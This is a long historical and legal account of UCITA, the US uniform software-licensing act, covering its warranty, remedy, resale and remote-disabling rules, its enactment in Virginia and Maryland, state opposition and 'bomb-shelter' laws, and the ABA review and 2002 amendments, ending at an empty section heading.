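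Some of UCITA's protections were new. A supplier that chose a combination of hardware and programs for a customer impliedly promised that they would work together. Under section 404, a business that supplied information to a client who relied on it impliedly promised that the information contained no errors caused by its failure to take reasonable care. This promise did not cover published information, such as an online encyclopedia. Nimmer argued that holding publishers liable for errors that were not their fault would discourage speech.

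Braucher found other losses for customers in UCITA's warranty rules. Article 2 lists six elements of ordinary quality, and Braucher counted only one that UCITA guaranteed to end users. Two is a fairer count, because the guarantee that a program would match the claims on its box covered end users as well as distributors. UCITA also required a program only to "reasonably conform" to a demonstration. Its comments required customers to have known of an advertising claim before relying on it as a warranty, which Braucher considered worse than existing case law.

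Section 406 allowed suppliers to disclaim all these implied warranties, including the new ones, usually with one conspicuous sentence or the words "as is". Nimmer saw implied warranties as a division of risk that the parties should be free to change. Article 2 takes the same approach, although about 18 states had changed its rule on disclaimers, mostly to protect consumers. Nimmer expected states to consider similar changes to UCITA. Braucher objected that a seller could know a customer was relying on it to choose compatible products and still disclaim responsibility for whether they worked together. The new warranties would therefore have mainly helped customers with enough bargaining power to keep them in the contract.

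UCITA did not require suppliers to disclose known defects. Nimmer answered that nobody could write complex software without errors, and that hiding a serious known defect might constitute fraud or breach an express warranty. Braucher thought many customers would avoid the problems if suppliers had to disclose them.

The rules on remedies changed the law more clearly in suppliers' favor. Under Article 2, a contract may limit a customer to repair or a refund. If the supplier provides neither, the customer can usually claim further losses, such as the value of lost data, according to Braucher. Section 803 allowed a contract to exclude those further losses and to state that the exclusion was independent of the repair or refund remedy. The exclusion could then survive even if the supplier never fixed the program or a court found the limited remedy unconscionable. To overcome it, the customer would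 have to show that the exclusion itself was unconscionable, and the act did not allow that finding for commercial losses.

Consumers did gain a more secure period in which to sue. Section 805 allowed a lawsuit within four years of a breach or one year after the customer should have discovered it, whichever was later, up to five years. A consumer contract could not shorten this period, a protection that Nimmer listed as new.

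### Limits on resale and criticism

Under Section 503, a term that prohibited a customer from transferring a licence was enforceable, so a buyer of the used program would get no rights under the licence. In mass-market licences, the term had to be conspicuous.

Braucher objected that this would interfere with gifts and with sales of used computers, which usually come with software, and that less competition from used products would raise the price of new ones. Braucher also feared that publishers would call every sale a licence to avoid the right to resell that federal copyright law gives the owner of a copy. Nimmer answered that copyright law had never required publishers to sell copies. Video shops rented copies, for example, and one federal appeals court had held that a software customer did not own a copy because the licence restricted its use too heavily. UCITA gave publishers a contract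 claim wherever federal law allowed one, but it did not settle the copyright question.

Some licences also prohibited customers from publishing test results or reviews. Kaner warned in October 1999 that UCITA would make these bans presumptively enforceable in mass-market contracts. However, section 105(b) allowed a court to reject a term that violated a "fundamental public policy" if that policy clearly outweighed the interest in enforcing the contract.

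Nimmer called this a new protection in a contract statute, and preferred it to a list of prohibited terms because a ban on comment might be reasonable in one deal and unacceptable in another. Braucher noted that judges could already refuse to enforce terms that violated public policy, and that the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the ALI's summary of contract law, did not require the policy to be "fundamental". Section 105(b) could therefore have narrowed that power. Establishing which terms were invalid would also have taken years of lawsuits, and trade journals had already said they would not risk being sued under such bans.

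### Disabling software remotely

UCITA had separate rules for programs built to stop on a set date and programs built to stop when the supplier sends a signal. Section 816 covered electronic self-help, in which a supplier responds to a breach by cancelling the licence and disabling the program without going to court. The August 2000 amendments banned electronic self-help in mass-market deals. In other deals, the customer had to agree separately to a self-help clause, and the supplier had to give 15 days' notice. The supplier could not disable a program if it had reason to know that doing so would seriously harm public health or safety.

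Section 605 allowed *automatic restraints*, such as code that stops a program when its licence expires or prevents a use that the contract forbids. A supplier that complied with the section was not liable for losses caused by the restraint.

Nimmer said that UCITA was the first statute to address electronic self-help expressly, and that it restricted a power some state laws let suppliers use even against consumers. Braucher thought that section 605 could defeat the ban. For example, a dealer might license a car's software one week at a time, and the car would stop working if the customer did not pay for the next week. The UCC let lenders and leasing companies disable business equipment but not consumer goods. Unlike repossession, disabling a car gives the lender nothing to resell and only puts pressure on the customer.

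The official text answered part of this objection. Section 605(f) barred suppliers from using a restraint as a remedy for breach, so a supplier could not simply send a shutdown signal after a missed payment. But it allowed code that worked automatically whether or not there was a breach, and the supplier could refuse to reverse the code's effect. Braucher's weekly licence would still have worked if UCITA applied to the car's software.

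Suppose a trucking company runs its dispatch system on a custom program installed on its own computers. The supplier says the company has missed a payment and cancels the licence. Under UCITA, the supplier could disable the program only if the company had separately agreed to a self-help clause, and only 15 days after the company's designated contact received a notice describing the breach. The company could reply that a shutdown would cost it $40,000 a day, and ask a court to intervene. If the supplier disabled the program in violation of these rules, the company could recover those losses even if the licence excluded them.

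If the licence had instead expired, the program could have stopped by itself on the last day, without notice. The trucking company would also have less protection if it used the program over the Internet on the supplier's computers. Sections 802 and 814 allowed a supplier to cut off online access without notice after a serious breach, and the contract could define which breaches were serious. Without UCITA, the company's rights would depend on its contract and its state's law on self-help.

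### A $100 program

A consumer in a state without UCITA orders a $100 program from a publisher, which sends it on a disc. During installation, a licence appears on the screen, and the consumer clicks "I agree". The licence specifies Maryland law, disclaims all implied warranties and prohibits resale, the last two in large capitals. The program crashes every day, and the consumer wants to get the money back or sell the disc.

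UCITA applies here only if a court accepts the choice of Maryland law. A court in the consumer's home state would decide that under its own rules. It might reject the choice because the deal had no reasonable connection to Maryland, or because UCITA violated a fundamental policy of the home state. Article 2 and the home state's consumer law would then apply. The table compares the results, using UCITA's uniform text.

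| Question | UCITA | Article 2 and ordinary consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| Could the consumer have rejected the terms? | Yes, before clicking, with a refund of the $100 and the cost of returning the disc | Perhaps, if the publisher offered a refund or the court did not enforce late terms |
| Is the consumer bound after clicking? | Yes, except by terms that UCITA makes unenforceable | Uncertain, because courts disagreed about terms shown after payment |
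| Does Maryland law apply? | Yes, but the home state's mandatory rules still protect the consumer | Only if the clause is part of the contract and passes the home state's tests |
| Is the warranty disclaimer valid? | Yes, unless a mandatory home-state rule forbids it and covers software | Usually, if it is part of the contract, but some states restrict disclaimers to consumers |
| Can the consumer resell the disc? | Not without breaching the licence, unless federal law overrides the ban | Yes, if the consumer owns the copy and no valid contract term forbids it |

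UCITA would therefore give this consumer a clearer right to refuse the licence, but a weaker position after accepting it. Under the older law, the consumer could argue that the sale was complete before the licence appeared, so the disclaimer and resale ban came too late. If that argument succeeded, Article 2's implied warranty would still apply, and a program that crashed every day would probably breach it.

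Maryland law was not ideal for the publisher, however. The state had extended its consumer protection statute to UCITA contracts, and Nimmer notes that it prohibited warranty disclaimers in consumer sales under Article 2. If that prohibition also covered licensed software, the disclaimer would fail under the law the publisher had chosen.

The result could be different for a download. If the consumer sued in a court that applied section 109, the mandatory rules of the publisher's state, rather than those of the consumer's home state, would limit the choice of Maryland law, and the consumer might not know which state the publisher was in.

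## Enactment in Virginia and Maryland, 2000 and 2001

Within six months of the ULC's vote in Denver, the legislatures of Virginia and Maryland were considering bills to enact UCITA. Leaders in both states wanted to attract technology companies and hoped to be first with the new law. Virginia became the first state to enact UCITA when its governor signed the act on March 14, 2000, but the act did not take effect until July 1, 2001. Maryland's governor signed its act on April 25, 2000, and it took effect on October 1 of that year, making Maryland the first state where UCITA applied.

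### Two months in Richmond

The Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a permanent commission of nine state legislators, had followed UCITA since 1998, when it was still a draft called Article 2B. In 1999, the commission assigned the subject to an advisory committee of two legislators and 27 citizens. The citizens included Carlyle Ring, a uniform law commissioner for Virginia who had chaired UCITA's drafting committee.

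The committee met three times between November 1999 and January 4, 2000, and heard ten witnesses. The supporters included two software trade associations, the Northern Virginia Technology Council and the ABA's adviser to the drafting committee. Librarians, a consumer group, and magazine and newspaper publishers spoke against the act. Some members worried that licences would override *fair use*, the copyright rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Ring replied that federal law would prevail over UCITA. The committee rejected, by 10 votes to 8, a motion to name fair use among the public policies that could make a licence term unenforceable. It made a few amendments and recommended the act by 12 votes to 6.

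Uniform law commissioners are supposed to seek enactment in their own states, so Ring was doing what the role required. But this meant the legislators' advisers heard the answers to many objections from the person who had led the drafting and also had a vote.

On January 12, the full commission voted 7 to 2 to introduce UCITA. It approved all its other bills that year unanimously, including UETA, according to its *Report of the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2000). Delegate Joe May, an engineer who ran an electronics company and had co-chaired the advisory committee, sponsored the House bill. Senator Edward Schrock sponsored an identical Senate bill.

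The General Assembly was due to adjourn in mid-March, which gave opponents about two months. May's bill passed the House 95–2 and the Senate 39–0. Webster (2000), in *Mid-Atlantic states vie to become the first to enact the controversial UCITA*, quotes an *InfoWorld* article complaining that the act had passed "almost without debate". A Richmond newspaper had reported that legislators admitted few of them had read it and said they were trusting the technology commission. *InfoWorld*'s writer opposed UCITA, but the legislators' own words support the complaint. On March 9, they passed a resolution ordering further study. In the resolution, they described UCITA as "a legal scheme which even legal professionals may have trouble understanding" and noted that other states might look to Virginia for guidance.

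The further study was part of a bargain with large companies that bought software. Reynolds Metals, Philip Morris, International Paper and Prudential, which all had headquarters or major operations in Virginia, had asked for a delay, according to Linux Today's *Virginia governor to sign UCITA bill Tuesday*. The Assembly delayed the effective date to July 2001 and told the technology commission to examine the act again. It also required suppliers to give 45 days' notice, up from 15, before disabling a business customer's software. FindLaw's *Enactment of UCITA in Virginia* calls the arrangement a political compromise. It let the act's backers announce that Virginia was first while giving critics more than a year to seek changes.

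Governor James Gilmore signed the act at a state technology conference with Steve Case, the chairman of AOL, a large online service based in Virginia, beside him. The Register (2000) reported that Gilmore told critics there was "plenty of time" for amendments.

### Maryland's technology package

In Maryland, House Speaker Casper Taylor and Senate President Thomas V. Mike Miller sponsored the act. The Business Software Alliance lobbied for it in both Maryland and Virginia, according to Computerworld. FindLaw's *Maryland's Year 2000 Technology Initiative* (2000) reports that Governor Parris Glendening signed it on the same day as 11 other technology laws. The others included laws creating a board of chief executives to advise on electronic commerce and a task force on a special court division for business and technology cases. Linux Today's *General Assembly passes bill on software regulation*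 quotes a Baltimore news site's report that called UCITA the "linchpin" of the package.

The governor's task force on electronic commerce had advised more study, according to Whiteford's *UCITA Spells Controversy...But Should It?* (2001), a law firm's guide to the Maryland act. Whiteford thinks the legislature went ahead because neither state wanted the other to look more progressive on technology.

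Opponents had more time in Maryland than in Virginia, and the votes were closer. The Maryland General Assembly's legislative history of the bill, *Maryland Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, shows that one floor amendment failed in the House 62–68. The House then passed the bill 83–50, and the Senate passed a different version 37–8. A conference committee settled the differences, and the final votes were 95–39 in the House and 36–8 in the Senate.

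Maryland's attorney general, Joseph Curran, was one of the 24 who had objected to UCITA before the ULC approved it. His office asked the legislature to exclude all consumer transactions. It did not get that exclusion, but it won some consumer amendments, which Braucher calls modest. In Braucher's view, the most important amendment extended the state's consumer protection statute to software licences.

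At least one of Maryland's other changes was significant. Whiteford reports that a supplier could not disclaim most implied warranties in a consumer contract. The disclaimer in the licence for the $100 program would therefore have failed. Maryland also prohibited suppliers from remotely disabling mass-market software and required them to give business customers 30 days' notice before disabling their programs.

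### Exclusions for organized industries

The industries that had opposed UCITA in 1999 mostly wanted to be excluded from it, and legislators found it easier to exclude them than to change the rules. In Virginia, according to Braucher, film companies, newspaper and magazine publishers, recording companies and telecommunications firms negotiated exclusions.

At the end of the advisory committee's last meeting in January 2000, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association of America said the association would drop its objection if the ULC accepted several amendments. Ring reported a similar offer from the magazine and newspaper publishers and described their amendments as mainly stylistic. The publishers had an exclusion by the end of the session.

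Maryland gave insurers a partial exclusion, but Braucher writes that it did not fully satisfy the industry or its regulators. That August, the ULC copied the industry exclusions into the uniform text but wrote its own clause for insurance, which insurers liked even less. The ULC left out Maryland's consumer amendments, including the limit on warranty disclaimers.

The ULC had a practical reason to add the exclusions, since film studios, publishers and telephone companies could afford to fight the act in every state capital and excluding them in the uniform text removed their motive. But the rules stayed the same for everyone else, including consumers, whose contracts Braucher expected to be the largest group of transactions under the act. The exclusions also gave the remaining opponents a new argument. The Virginia Citizens Consumer Council listed the excluded industries when it asked for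 an exclusion for consumers.

Some of the exclusions may have an innocent explanation. A film studio or a telephone company already had settled contract practices or a regulator, and might reasonably have wanted to be exempt from a new statute. Still, a legislator in a third state could ask why so many businesses that sold information did not want to be covered by a law written for such sales.

### Virginia's second study

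The technology commission set up another advisory committee, with 27 members, which met five times around the state between June and November 2000. May and Schrock, the sponsors of the act, co-chaired it. The legislature had reserved seats for two technology councils, manufacturers, insurers and librarians. The final membership included six regional technology councils, AOL, Bell Atlantic, Ring, the attorney general's office and one representative of the state's main consumer council.

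Anyone could propose an amendment, but they had to attend a meeting and present its exact wording, the reasons for it and its likely effects. The committee voted on which proposals to keep for its final meeting, voted on those again there, and sent those that passed to the commission. This kept the discussion specific, but it suited companies with lawyers better than members of the public who found the act unfair and could not redraft it.

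The Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Uniform Computer Information Transaction Act* (2001) records that the consumer council wanted to exempt consumers from the act until the legislature had seen how it worked between businesses. The council compared software with credit cards, which people had come to trust after Congress limited their liability for stolen cards. The committee rejected the exemption 15 to 9.

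Librarians feared that a publisher could use the act's opt-in rule to bring a printed book under UCITA along with its CD-ROM, and then restrict copying that copyright law allowed. An amendment to confine the act to the disc failed by 9 votes to 14. All five technology council representatives who voted opposed it, as did AOL's representative and Ring. The manufacturers' association, the attorney general's office, a law professor and the librarians voted for it. The amendment might well have passed if the committee had included fewer technology council representatives.

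Business customers did better. Circuit City, an electronics retailer based in Virginia, pointed out a gap in the rules on disabling software. If a licence allowed either side to end it at will, a supplier that suspected a breach could avoid the required 45 days' notice and any liability for the customer's losses by terminating the licence and triggering a built-in restraint. Circuit City proposed that a supplier with a choice between the two methods should have to follow the stricter rules. The committee agreed unanimously. The commission at first rejected the change, which it thought blurred the line between the two methods, but adopted a revised version in January 2001.

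Another successful amendment, from Nationwide Insurance, let a customer transfer a licence in a merger, even if the licence prohibited it, when the transfer was necessary to keep the customer's computer systems intact or compatible. Delegate William Bennett, who had voted against introducing UCITA a year earlier, filed a dissent on behalf of software suppliers. He gave the example of a company with 10 employees that pays a small-company fee and then merges with one that has 100,000. Everyone at the merged company could use the program, and the supplier could not prevent this even by negotiating a different term. Bennett knew of no other Virginia law that imposed such a mandatory rule on commercial parties. The amendment was a considerable concession, because UCITA's sponsors had defended the statute as protecting freedom of contract.

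May (2001), in *UCITA and the Virginia General Assembly*, counts more than 70 proposed amendments, of which the committee adopted 23. The Assembly passed the resulting bill in early 2001, with a final House vote of 96–1. Its main changes were:

- Suppliers could not remotely disable mass-market software.
- A term did not become part of a mass-market licence unless the customer could view it both before and after agreeing to it.
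- A licence could not stop customers from criticizing or comparing a product, unless other law prohibited them from doing so.
- Nonprofit libraries, archives and schools could lend, preserve and teach from physical copies, unless they had agreed to a conspicuous term that said otherwise.
- Customers could transfer licences in some mergers.

A separate bill, which passed the Senate 40–0 in its final form, made clear that Virginia's consumer protection statute covered software licences. The attorney general's office already read the statute that way, but a member of the first advisory committee had acknowledged that existing consumer laws might not cover licences.

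The study therefore dealt with several of the complaints critics had made since the drafting, but not others. Publishers could still show customers the terms for the first time after payment, as long as they did so before the customer agreed. They could also still sell software "as is" to consumers and choose a distant court for disputes.

### Three texts for two states

Before Virginia's act took effect, a lawyer for a technology contractor argued in Nextgov's *A law anything but uniform* that states were certain to adopt UCITA in different forms. Most of the other states that had considered it that year had added their own amendments. The table compares the two enacted versions with the uniform text as the ULC amended it in August 2000. The Virginia column includes the Assembly's 2001 changes.

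| Subject | Maryland | Virginia | Uniform text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before disabling a business customer's software | 30 days | 45 days | 15 days |
| Disclaiming implied warranties to consumers | Mostly ineffective | Allowed | Allowed |
| Licence terms that ban criticism | A court may reject them on public policy grounds | Unenforceable, with exceptions | A court may reject them on public policy grounds |
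| Choice of court in a mass-market licence | A Maryland court decides whether the clause is valid | Valid unless unreasonable and unjust | Valid unless unreasonable and unjust |
| Insurance | Partly excluded | No agreement by early 2001 | Partly excluded, on different terms |

The versions diverged further in 2001, when Maryland passed a bill exempting programs supplied without a licence fee from one of the implied warranties (Maryland General Assembly, *Maryland Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, 2001).

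The two states' versions still shared much of their text, including the basic rules on scope and assent, but they differed on the most disputed points. A supplier that wanted one national form for disabling business software would have had to use Virginia's 45-day period, or choose one state's law and hope that courts elsewhere accepted the choice, which was the kind of work its lawyers already faced before UCITA.

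### The promise of jobs

Gilmore predicted that UCITA would help Virginia's technology and manufacturing economies grow. State leaders thought it could benefit AOL and dozens of other technology companies in Washington's suburbs, according to E-Commerce Times. In Maryland, Taylor told The Washington Times (2000) that the proposed technology court could help attract Internet companies if the state moved quickly. FindLaw's *Maryland Adopts Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* describes UCITA as a signal to the industry that Maryland was friendly to business.

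The official evidence offers little support for these hopes. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Maryland Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000) found no direct effect on state finances and did not estimate new jobs. It said the bill could affect small businesses, but only by changing the cost of negotiating contracts and resolving disputes. The Virginia study's conclusions recommend two bills and do not mention jobs.

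Braucher called the jobs claim a myth, citing unnamed corporate location specialists who said that an educated workforce mattered most to technology companies and that a law like UCITA would have little or no effect.

Braucher's other argument, that publishers could choose a state's law without moving there, is stronger because it follows from the act itself. A supplier's location did matter for downloads, since it determined which mandatory consumer rules applied. But this would have drawn publishers to states with weak consumer laws, not to Maryland, which had just strengthened its own.

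Quick enactment might still have persuaded some executives that a state would treat them well on taxes or regulation. Any effect on employment would have been hard to separate from other causes, because Maryland passed UCITA along with 11 other technology laws, and technology shares began to collapse in the same month that Gilmore signed Virginia's act.

The promise of attracting companies appealed to politicians even if it was doubtful. Enacting UCITA cost a state almost nothing, and many of the customers who would be bound by it lived and voted elsewhere. But the same argument could not persuade every state. Once one state had been the first to enact UCITA and another the first to apply it, a third had less to announce. And if every state had enacted it, as the ULC wanted, none would have had an advantage in attracting companies.

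## Opposition in other states and the end of promotion, 2000 to 2003

Virginia and Maryland had competed to be the first state to enact UCITA, but no other state enacted it. Bills failed around the country, and four legislatures passed laws to protect their residents from the act. The ULC also failed to win the ABA's approval, and in August 2003, four years after the vote in Denver, it stopped promoting UCITA.

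### The bills that failed

The main opponent was a national coalition, Americans for Fair Electronic Commerce Transactions (AFFECT). AFFECT said that more than 20 states had considered UCITA since 2000 without enacting it, in a press release that Okerson (2003) forwarded in *ALA News Re. NCCUSL ANNOUNCES DECISION ON UCITA AND PRESS RELEASE*.

Braucher wrote in *A Setback for E-Consumers* in May 2000 that UCITA bills in Illinois and New Jersey were on hold and that nobody had introduced one in California or Massachusetts. California and Massachusetts were already technology centers, which weakened the argument that a state needed UCITA to become one.

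The table lists bills whose progress is described in contemporary accounts. The entries for Hawaii, Delaware and Oklahoma's first bill are less certain than the others because they rely on *as may be enacted by the state of Minnesota*, a translators' forum thread that quotes an undated law firm note. *Task force to review UCITA* (Okerson, 2001) is the source for the bills still pending in August 2001.

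| Place | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hawaii | A bill failed, probably in 2000 |
| Illinois | On hold in May 2000, and later failed |
| New Jersey | On hold in May 2000, then under study |
| Delaware | Introduced but never enacted |
| District of Columbia | Still pending in August 2001, never enacted |
| Washington | Still pending in August 2001, never enacted |
| Oklahoma | An early bill failed, and a second died in a Senate committee in February 2003 |
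| Nevada | Introduced on March 24, 2003, and dead by April 12 |

The same forum thread quotes another law firm on Minnesota, where the attorney general opposed UCITA and the state's own uniform law commissioners, who would normally have promoted the act, voted against it.

Supporters had targeted Oklahoma, among other states, for 2003, but its Senate Appropriations Committee let the bill die in February, according to Insurance Journal's *UCITA Legislation Dies in Okla; NCCUSL Withdraws Resolution Before ABA* (2003). Nevada's bill lasted less than three weeks. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and it then failed at a legislative deadline, according to the official history, Nevada Legislature's *SB463* (2003), which lists no hearing or vote.

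To enact UCITA in a state, supporters usually needed majorities in two chambers and the governor's signature, but opponents could block it with one reluctant committee. Legislators who did not want to offend either software companies or their customers could let the bill die by doing nothing.

Some of the bills to adopt UCITA failed without a real contest. In August 2001, the ULC suspended its lobbying while an ABA group reviewed the act. But Microsoft, AOL and other supporters had not promised to suspend theirs, and no state had followed Maryland in enacting it during the 15 months before the pause, when the ULC was still campaigning.

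### A coalition of software customers

Library associations helped found AFFECT, and the American Library Association's legislative counsel, Miriam Nisbet, became its president. The coalition had more than 60 members, including retailers, manufacturers, financial institutions, consumer advocates and technology professionals. Insurers' trade associations also fought the act in the states.

Consumer groups and large companies seldom lobby together on contract law, but they did so against UCITA because banks and insurers buy far more software than they sell. The exclusions that had satisfied film studios and telephone companies did not solve this problem. A studio wanted its own contracts excluded, but an insurer whose policies were excluded would still be a customer under UCITA whenever it licensed software to process claims.

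Most of UCITA's mass-market protections did not cover the site licenses and custom programs that such companies depended on. The companies could negotiate, but a supplier favored by the default rules could charge for waiving them. The Society for Information Management (2003), which represented technology executives from more than 2,200 corporations, told ABA delegates that UCITA remained unfairly biased toward vendors. eWeek's *Knock UCITA Out* listed Caterpillar, the construction machinery maker, among the corporate opponents.

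AFFECT's proposed amendments, which the UCITA Standby Committee's *Agenda* (2001) sets out, give a more exact idea of what worried business customers. Several would have meant little to someone with one home computer:

- If a licence did not specify how many people could use a program, UCITA allowed a reasonable number. AFFECT wanted an unlimited number.
- If a licence did not specify how long it lasted, UCITA made it perpetual only in certain cases. AFFECT wanted it to be perpetual in all of them, unless the customer breached the contract.
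- AFFECT wanted customers to be able to transfer licences in mergers, reorganizations and sales of a business, even if the licence prohibited it.

The committee objected in its notes that unlimited use might conflict with federal copyright law and that no state had a rule like AFFECT's on duration. These objections were fair, because business customers were asking for better terms on these points than existing law gave them.

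The insurers' complaints about UCITA's own rules had a firmer basis. In Insurance Journal, John Lobert of the Alliance of American Insurers said that validating shrink-wrap licences would let vendors dictate terms and raise insurers' costs. After the Oklahoma bill died, John Marlow of the American Insurance Association said in Claims Journal's *AIA Calls UCITA Defeat in Okla. a 'Victory for Insurers'* (2003) that the bill would in effect have let software vendors regulate insurance. He cited remote shutdowns and warranty disclaimers that arrived after the sale. "Regulate" is too strong, but an insurer whose claims system stopped could lose far more than the price of the program.

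Insurers were also well placed to oppose a state bill. States regulate most insurance, so the industry already had lobbyists who knew the legislators. *The Politics and Promise of Ucita* points out that UCITA had alienated some of the commercial interests that had supported the UCC. Consumer groups and librarians could explain why the act was unfair to ordinary users, and the businesses that joined them made it hard for supporters to dismiss the opposition as anti-business.

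### Bomb-shelter laws

Reed Smith had warned clients in 1999 that enacting UCITA in even one state was likely to affect contracts in every state, including those that defeated the bill, because UCITA let suppliers choose the enacting state's law for customers elsewhere. Customers could ask a court in their own state to reject that choice, but they would have to go through a lawsuit to find out whether the court would do so, unless their legislature settled the question in advance.

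In Insurance Journal's *Alliance Hails Enactment of VT Electronic Commerce Bill* (2003), Frank O'Brien of the Alliance of American Insurers warned that suppliers could choose Maryland or Virginia law for deals that had nothing to do with either state. A state might therefore pass a law to block another state's statute. UCITA's opponents called such laws "bomb shelters".

Suppose an Iowa machine shop licenses a design program under a form that chooses Virginia law. The supplier later sues the shop in Iowa for unpaid fees. Under Iowa's law, the court would go through these steps:

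1. It checks whether the chosen state has enacted UCITA or "any substantially similar law". Virginia has.
2. It asks whether UCITA would govern the agreement if Virginia law applied. It would, because the agreement licenses computer information.
3. It asks whether the party resisting the clause lives in Iowa or has its principal place of business there. The shop does.
4. The clause is therefore "voidable". If the shop rejects it, the court applies Iowa law to the contract.

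The shop's objection removes only the choice-of-law clause. The court would judge the warranty disclaimer, the limits on damages and the other terms under Iowa law, and might enforce them all.

Unlike a void clause, a voidable one usually remains in force unless the protected party objects. An Iowa consumer might prefer to keep a clause that chose Maryland law, since Maryland did not let suppliers disclaim most implied warranties to consumers. Iowa's law also protects Iowa suppliers, because it covers any resident against whom the other side tries to enforce the clause.

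Four states passed such laws:

| State | Enacted | Particular features |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 2000 | Temporary at first, permanent from 2003 |
| North Carolina | 2001 | No contract can waive it, and it ends if the state enacts UCITA |
| West Virginia | 2001 | No expiry date and no express ban on waiver |
| Vermont | 2003, effective January 1, 2004 | Same two provisions as North Carolina |

Iowa's bomb shelter was initially temporary. Iowa Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, which contains both the state's version of UETA and the shelter, set the shelter to expire on July 1, 2001. The legislature also stated that it intended to consider UCITA during its 2001 session, so the shelter would protect residents while legislators decided. They changed the expiration date in 2001 and again in 2002, then removed the expiration date with Iowa Legislature's *House File 456* (2003).

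Vermont also enacted a bomb shelter and a version of UETA in one bill, which Governor Jim Douglas signed on May 29 (Claims Journal, 2003). Iowa and Vermont thus accepted one of the ULC's two electronic commerce acts of 1999 while blocking the other. This is hard to explain as hostility to electronic commerce or to uniform acts in general.

The bomb-shelter laws of Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia use nearly the same core wording. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Choice of law in computer information agreement* (2001) adds provisions on waiver and expiry, which the Vermont General Assembly (2003) copied. The West Virginia Legislature's *Choice of law for computer information agreements* has neither provision, so a supplier there might try to include a waiver in its licence. Even so, the laws against UCITA were more uniform than the two enactments of UCITA.

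These laws had limited reach, however. *Proposed Uniform State Licensing Law Is Losing Ground*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale from before Vermont acted, explains that they worked best when the customer was sued in its own state. If the supplier sued the Iowa shop in Virginia, the shop would have to persuade a Virginia court either that it had no power to hear the case or that it should apply Iowa law despite the contract. The firm thought such arguments would be difficult but not impossible.

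A supplier could improve its position by also choosing a Virginia court in the licence, which UCITA would usually enforce. The bomb-shelter laws covered only the choice of law. If the supplier won in Virginia, Iowa's courts would generally have to enforce the judgment, because the US Constitution requires states to respect one another's judgments.

This limit probably mattered little to most consumers, because a publisher would rarely sue over a $100 program in any state. Business customers had more reason to worry, and for them the laws were useful mainly as a bargaining point and as a warning to other legislatures. New York and Ohio were considering similar laws when WilmerHale wrote.

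### The bar association's review

In July 2001, the ABA's Tort and Insurance Practice Section proposed that the House of Delegates oppose UCITA in every state and ask the ULC to withdraw and extensively revise it. On August 2, before the delegates could vote, the ABA's Board of Governors created a task force to study the act, and the ULC agreed to suspend its lobbying until the study was complete. This arrangement spared the ULC an immediate defeat but gave critics a forum outside the ULC.

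Judge John Vittone chaired the resulting ABA working group, which had nine members. The group met the ULC's UCITA standby committee in Washington from November 16 to 18. That committee looked after the act once the drafting was finished, and its chair was Carlyle Ring, who had also led the drafting. According to the American Library Association's *Summary Report of UCITA Activities* (2002), there were more than 70 proposed amendments to consider at the meeting, 39 of them from AFFECT. The attorneys general of 32 states and two territories had signed a letter against UCITA, compared with 24 attorneys general in July 1999.

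The working group issued its report, signed by eight members, on January 31, 2002. They found UCITA "daunting even for knowledgeable lawyers to understand and apply". They wrote that it would not provide the clarity and certainty that are the main purpose of a uniform law, and predicted that only lawsuits would settle the disputes it caused. They also objected that it encouraged suppliers to withhold terms until after the sale, and recommended a complete redraft.

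This criticism was more damaging than another complaint about fairness because the ULC had argued that existing law was uncertain and that a statute would fix this. If experienced lawyers could not tell what UCITA meant, businesses would have to learn a long new act and still wait for courts to explain it. Supporters also could not easily dismiss eight of nine reviewers as consumer advocates who had lost an argument.

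The standby committee's chair responded by appointing three of the committee's members, commissioners from Wisconsin, Ohio and Missouri, to a subcommittee on clarity. UCITA's reporter, Nimmer, took part in the discussions. In its report, which NCCUSL issued in May 2002, the subcommittee noted that the working group had accepted that a law on this subject had to be complex and had not proposed specific wording to make it clearer.

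The subcommittee held five conference calls, each of at least two hours. It proposed subheadings, moved related sections closer together, divided the long section on assent into two and asked Nimmer to add examples to the official comments. These changes would have helped a reader find the right rule, but some of the difficulty came from policy decisions that the subcommittee's instructions did not allow it to reopen. For example, a lawyer advising a customer about terms shown after payment would still have had to combine the rules on assent, refunds, mass-market licences and earlier promises.

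### The 2002 amendments

Accounts differ on the number of amendments because they count different things. The standby committee released 19 proposals in late December 2001, before the working group reported. The American Bankruptcy Institute dates these 19 to 2002, the year the ULC voted on the amendments. By then, the committee had also drafted responses to the ABA report, and the clarity subcommittee had added its edits. Some accounts give a total of 38, which probably covers this larger package. Neither total is a good measure of how far the act changed, since one item might add a heading and another might make a contract term unenforceable.

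The draft of May 2002 met several complaints part of the way:

| Complaint | Proposed change | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Customers saw terms only after paying | Customers would have to be told about the refund and be able to keep a copy of the terms | The publisher could still wait until after payment |
| Licences banned criticism | A ban would be unenforceable if the product was available to the general public | A court would still have to weigh bans in other deals |
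| Suppliers could hide known defects | The law on fraud and deceptive practices would continue to apply | UCITA would create no new duty to disclose |
| Licences banned *reverse engineering*, or taking a program apart to see how it works | Customers could do this if it was necessary to make another program work with it | Bans for other purposes would depend on public policy |
| A form could remove the right to leave when the supplier changed an important term | Suppliers using UCITA's procedure for changes could not remove this right | Other law would govern changes made in other ways |

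The consumer with the $100 program could therefore have published a review of its daily crashes. But the consumer would still have seen the licence only after paying, and UCITA would have allowed the publisher to disclaim every implied warranty.

Two changes show how hard it was to repair the act one section at a time. AFFECT had objected to UCITA's rules for licences that did not specify the number of users or the duration. The committee proposed to delete both rules and leave the questions to other law. But the rule on duration had made some licences perpetual, including those for many programs sold for a single fixed fee. Under general contract law, either party could usually end an agreement of indefinite length. A customer who had paid once for such a program would therefore have had a better claim to keep using it under the deleted rule.

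AFFECT said in January 2002 that the 19 proposals gave "the appearance of compromise, without the substance". That is a reasonable description of the change on defects, which mostly confirmed that existing law still applied, but it is unfair to the changes on criticism and reverse engineering, which would have given customers rights that a licence could not remove.

The ULC approved amendments at its annual meeting in Tucson in August 2002. According to a library account of the meeting on Educational CyberPlayGround, the standby committee called the changes substantive, while the libraries thought many of them were small. The two sides also disagreed over remote disabling. Nisbet told the Associated Press (2002) that a new restriction should not give people much comfort because it applied only when a customer terminated the licence agreement. The AP cited Microsoft's plan for a Windows XP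 update that would not load on some illegal copies.

### Doubts inside the ULC

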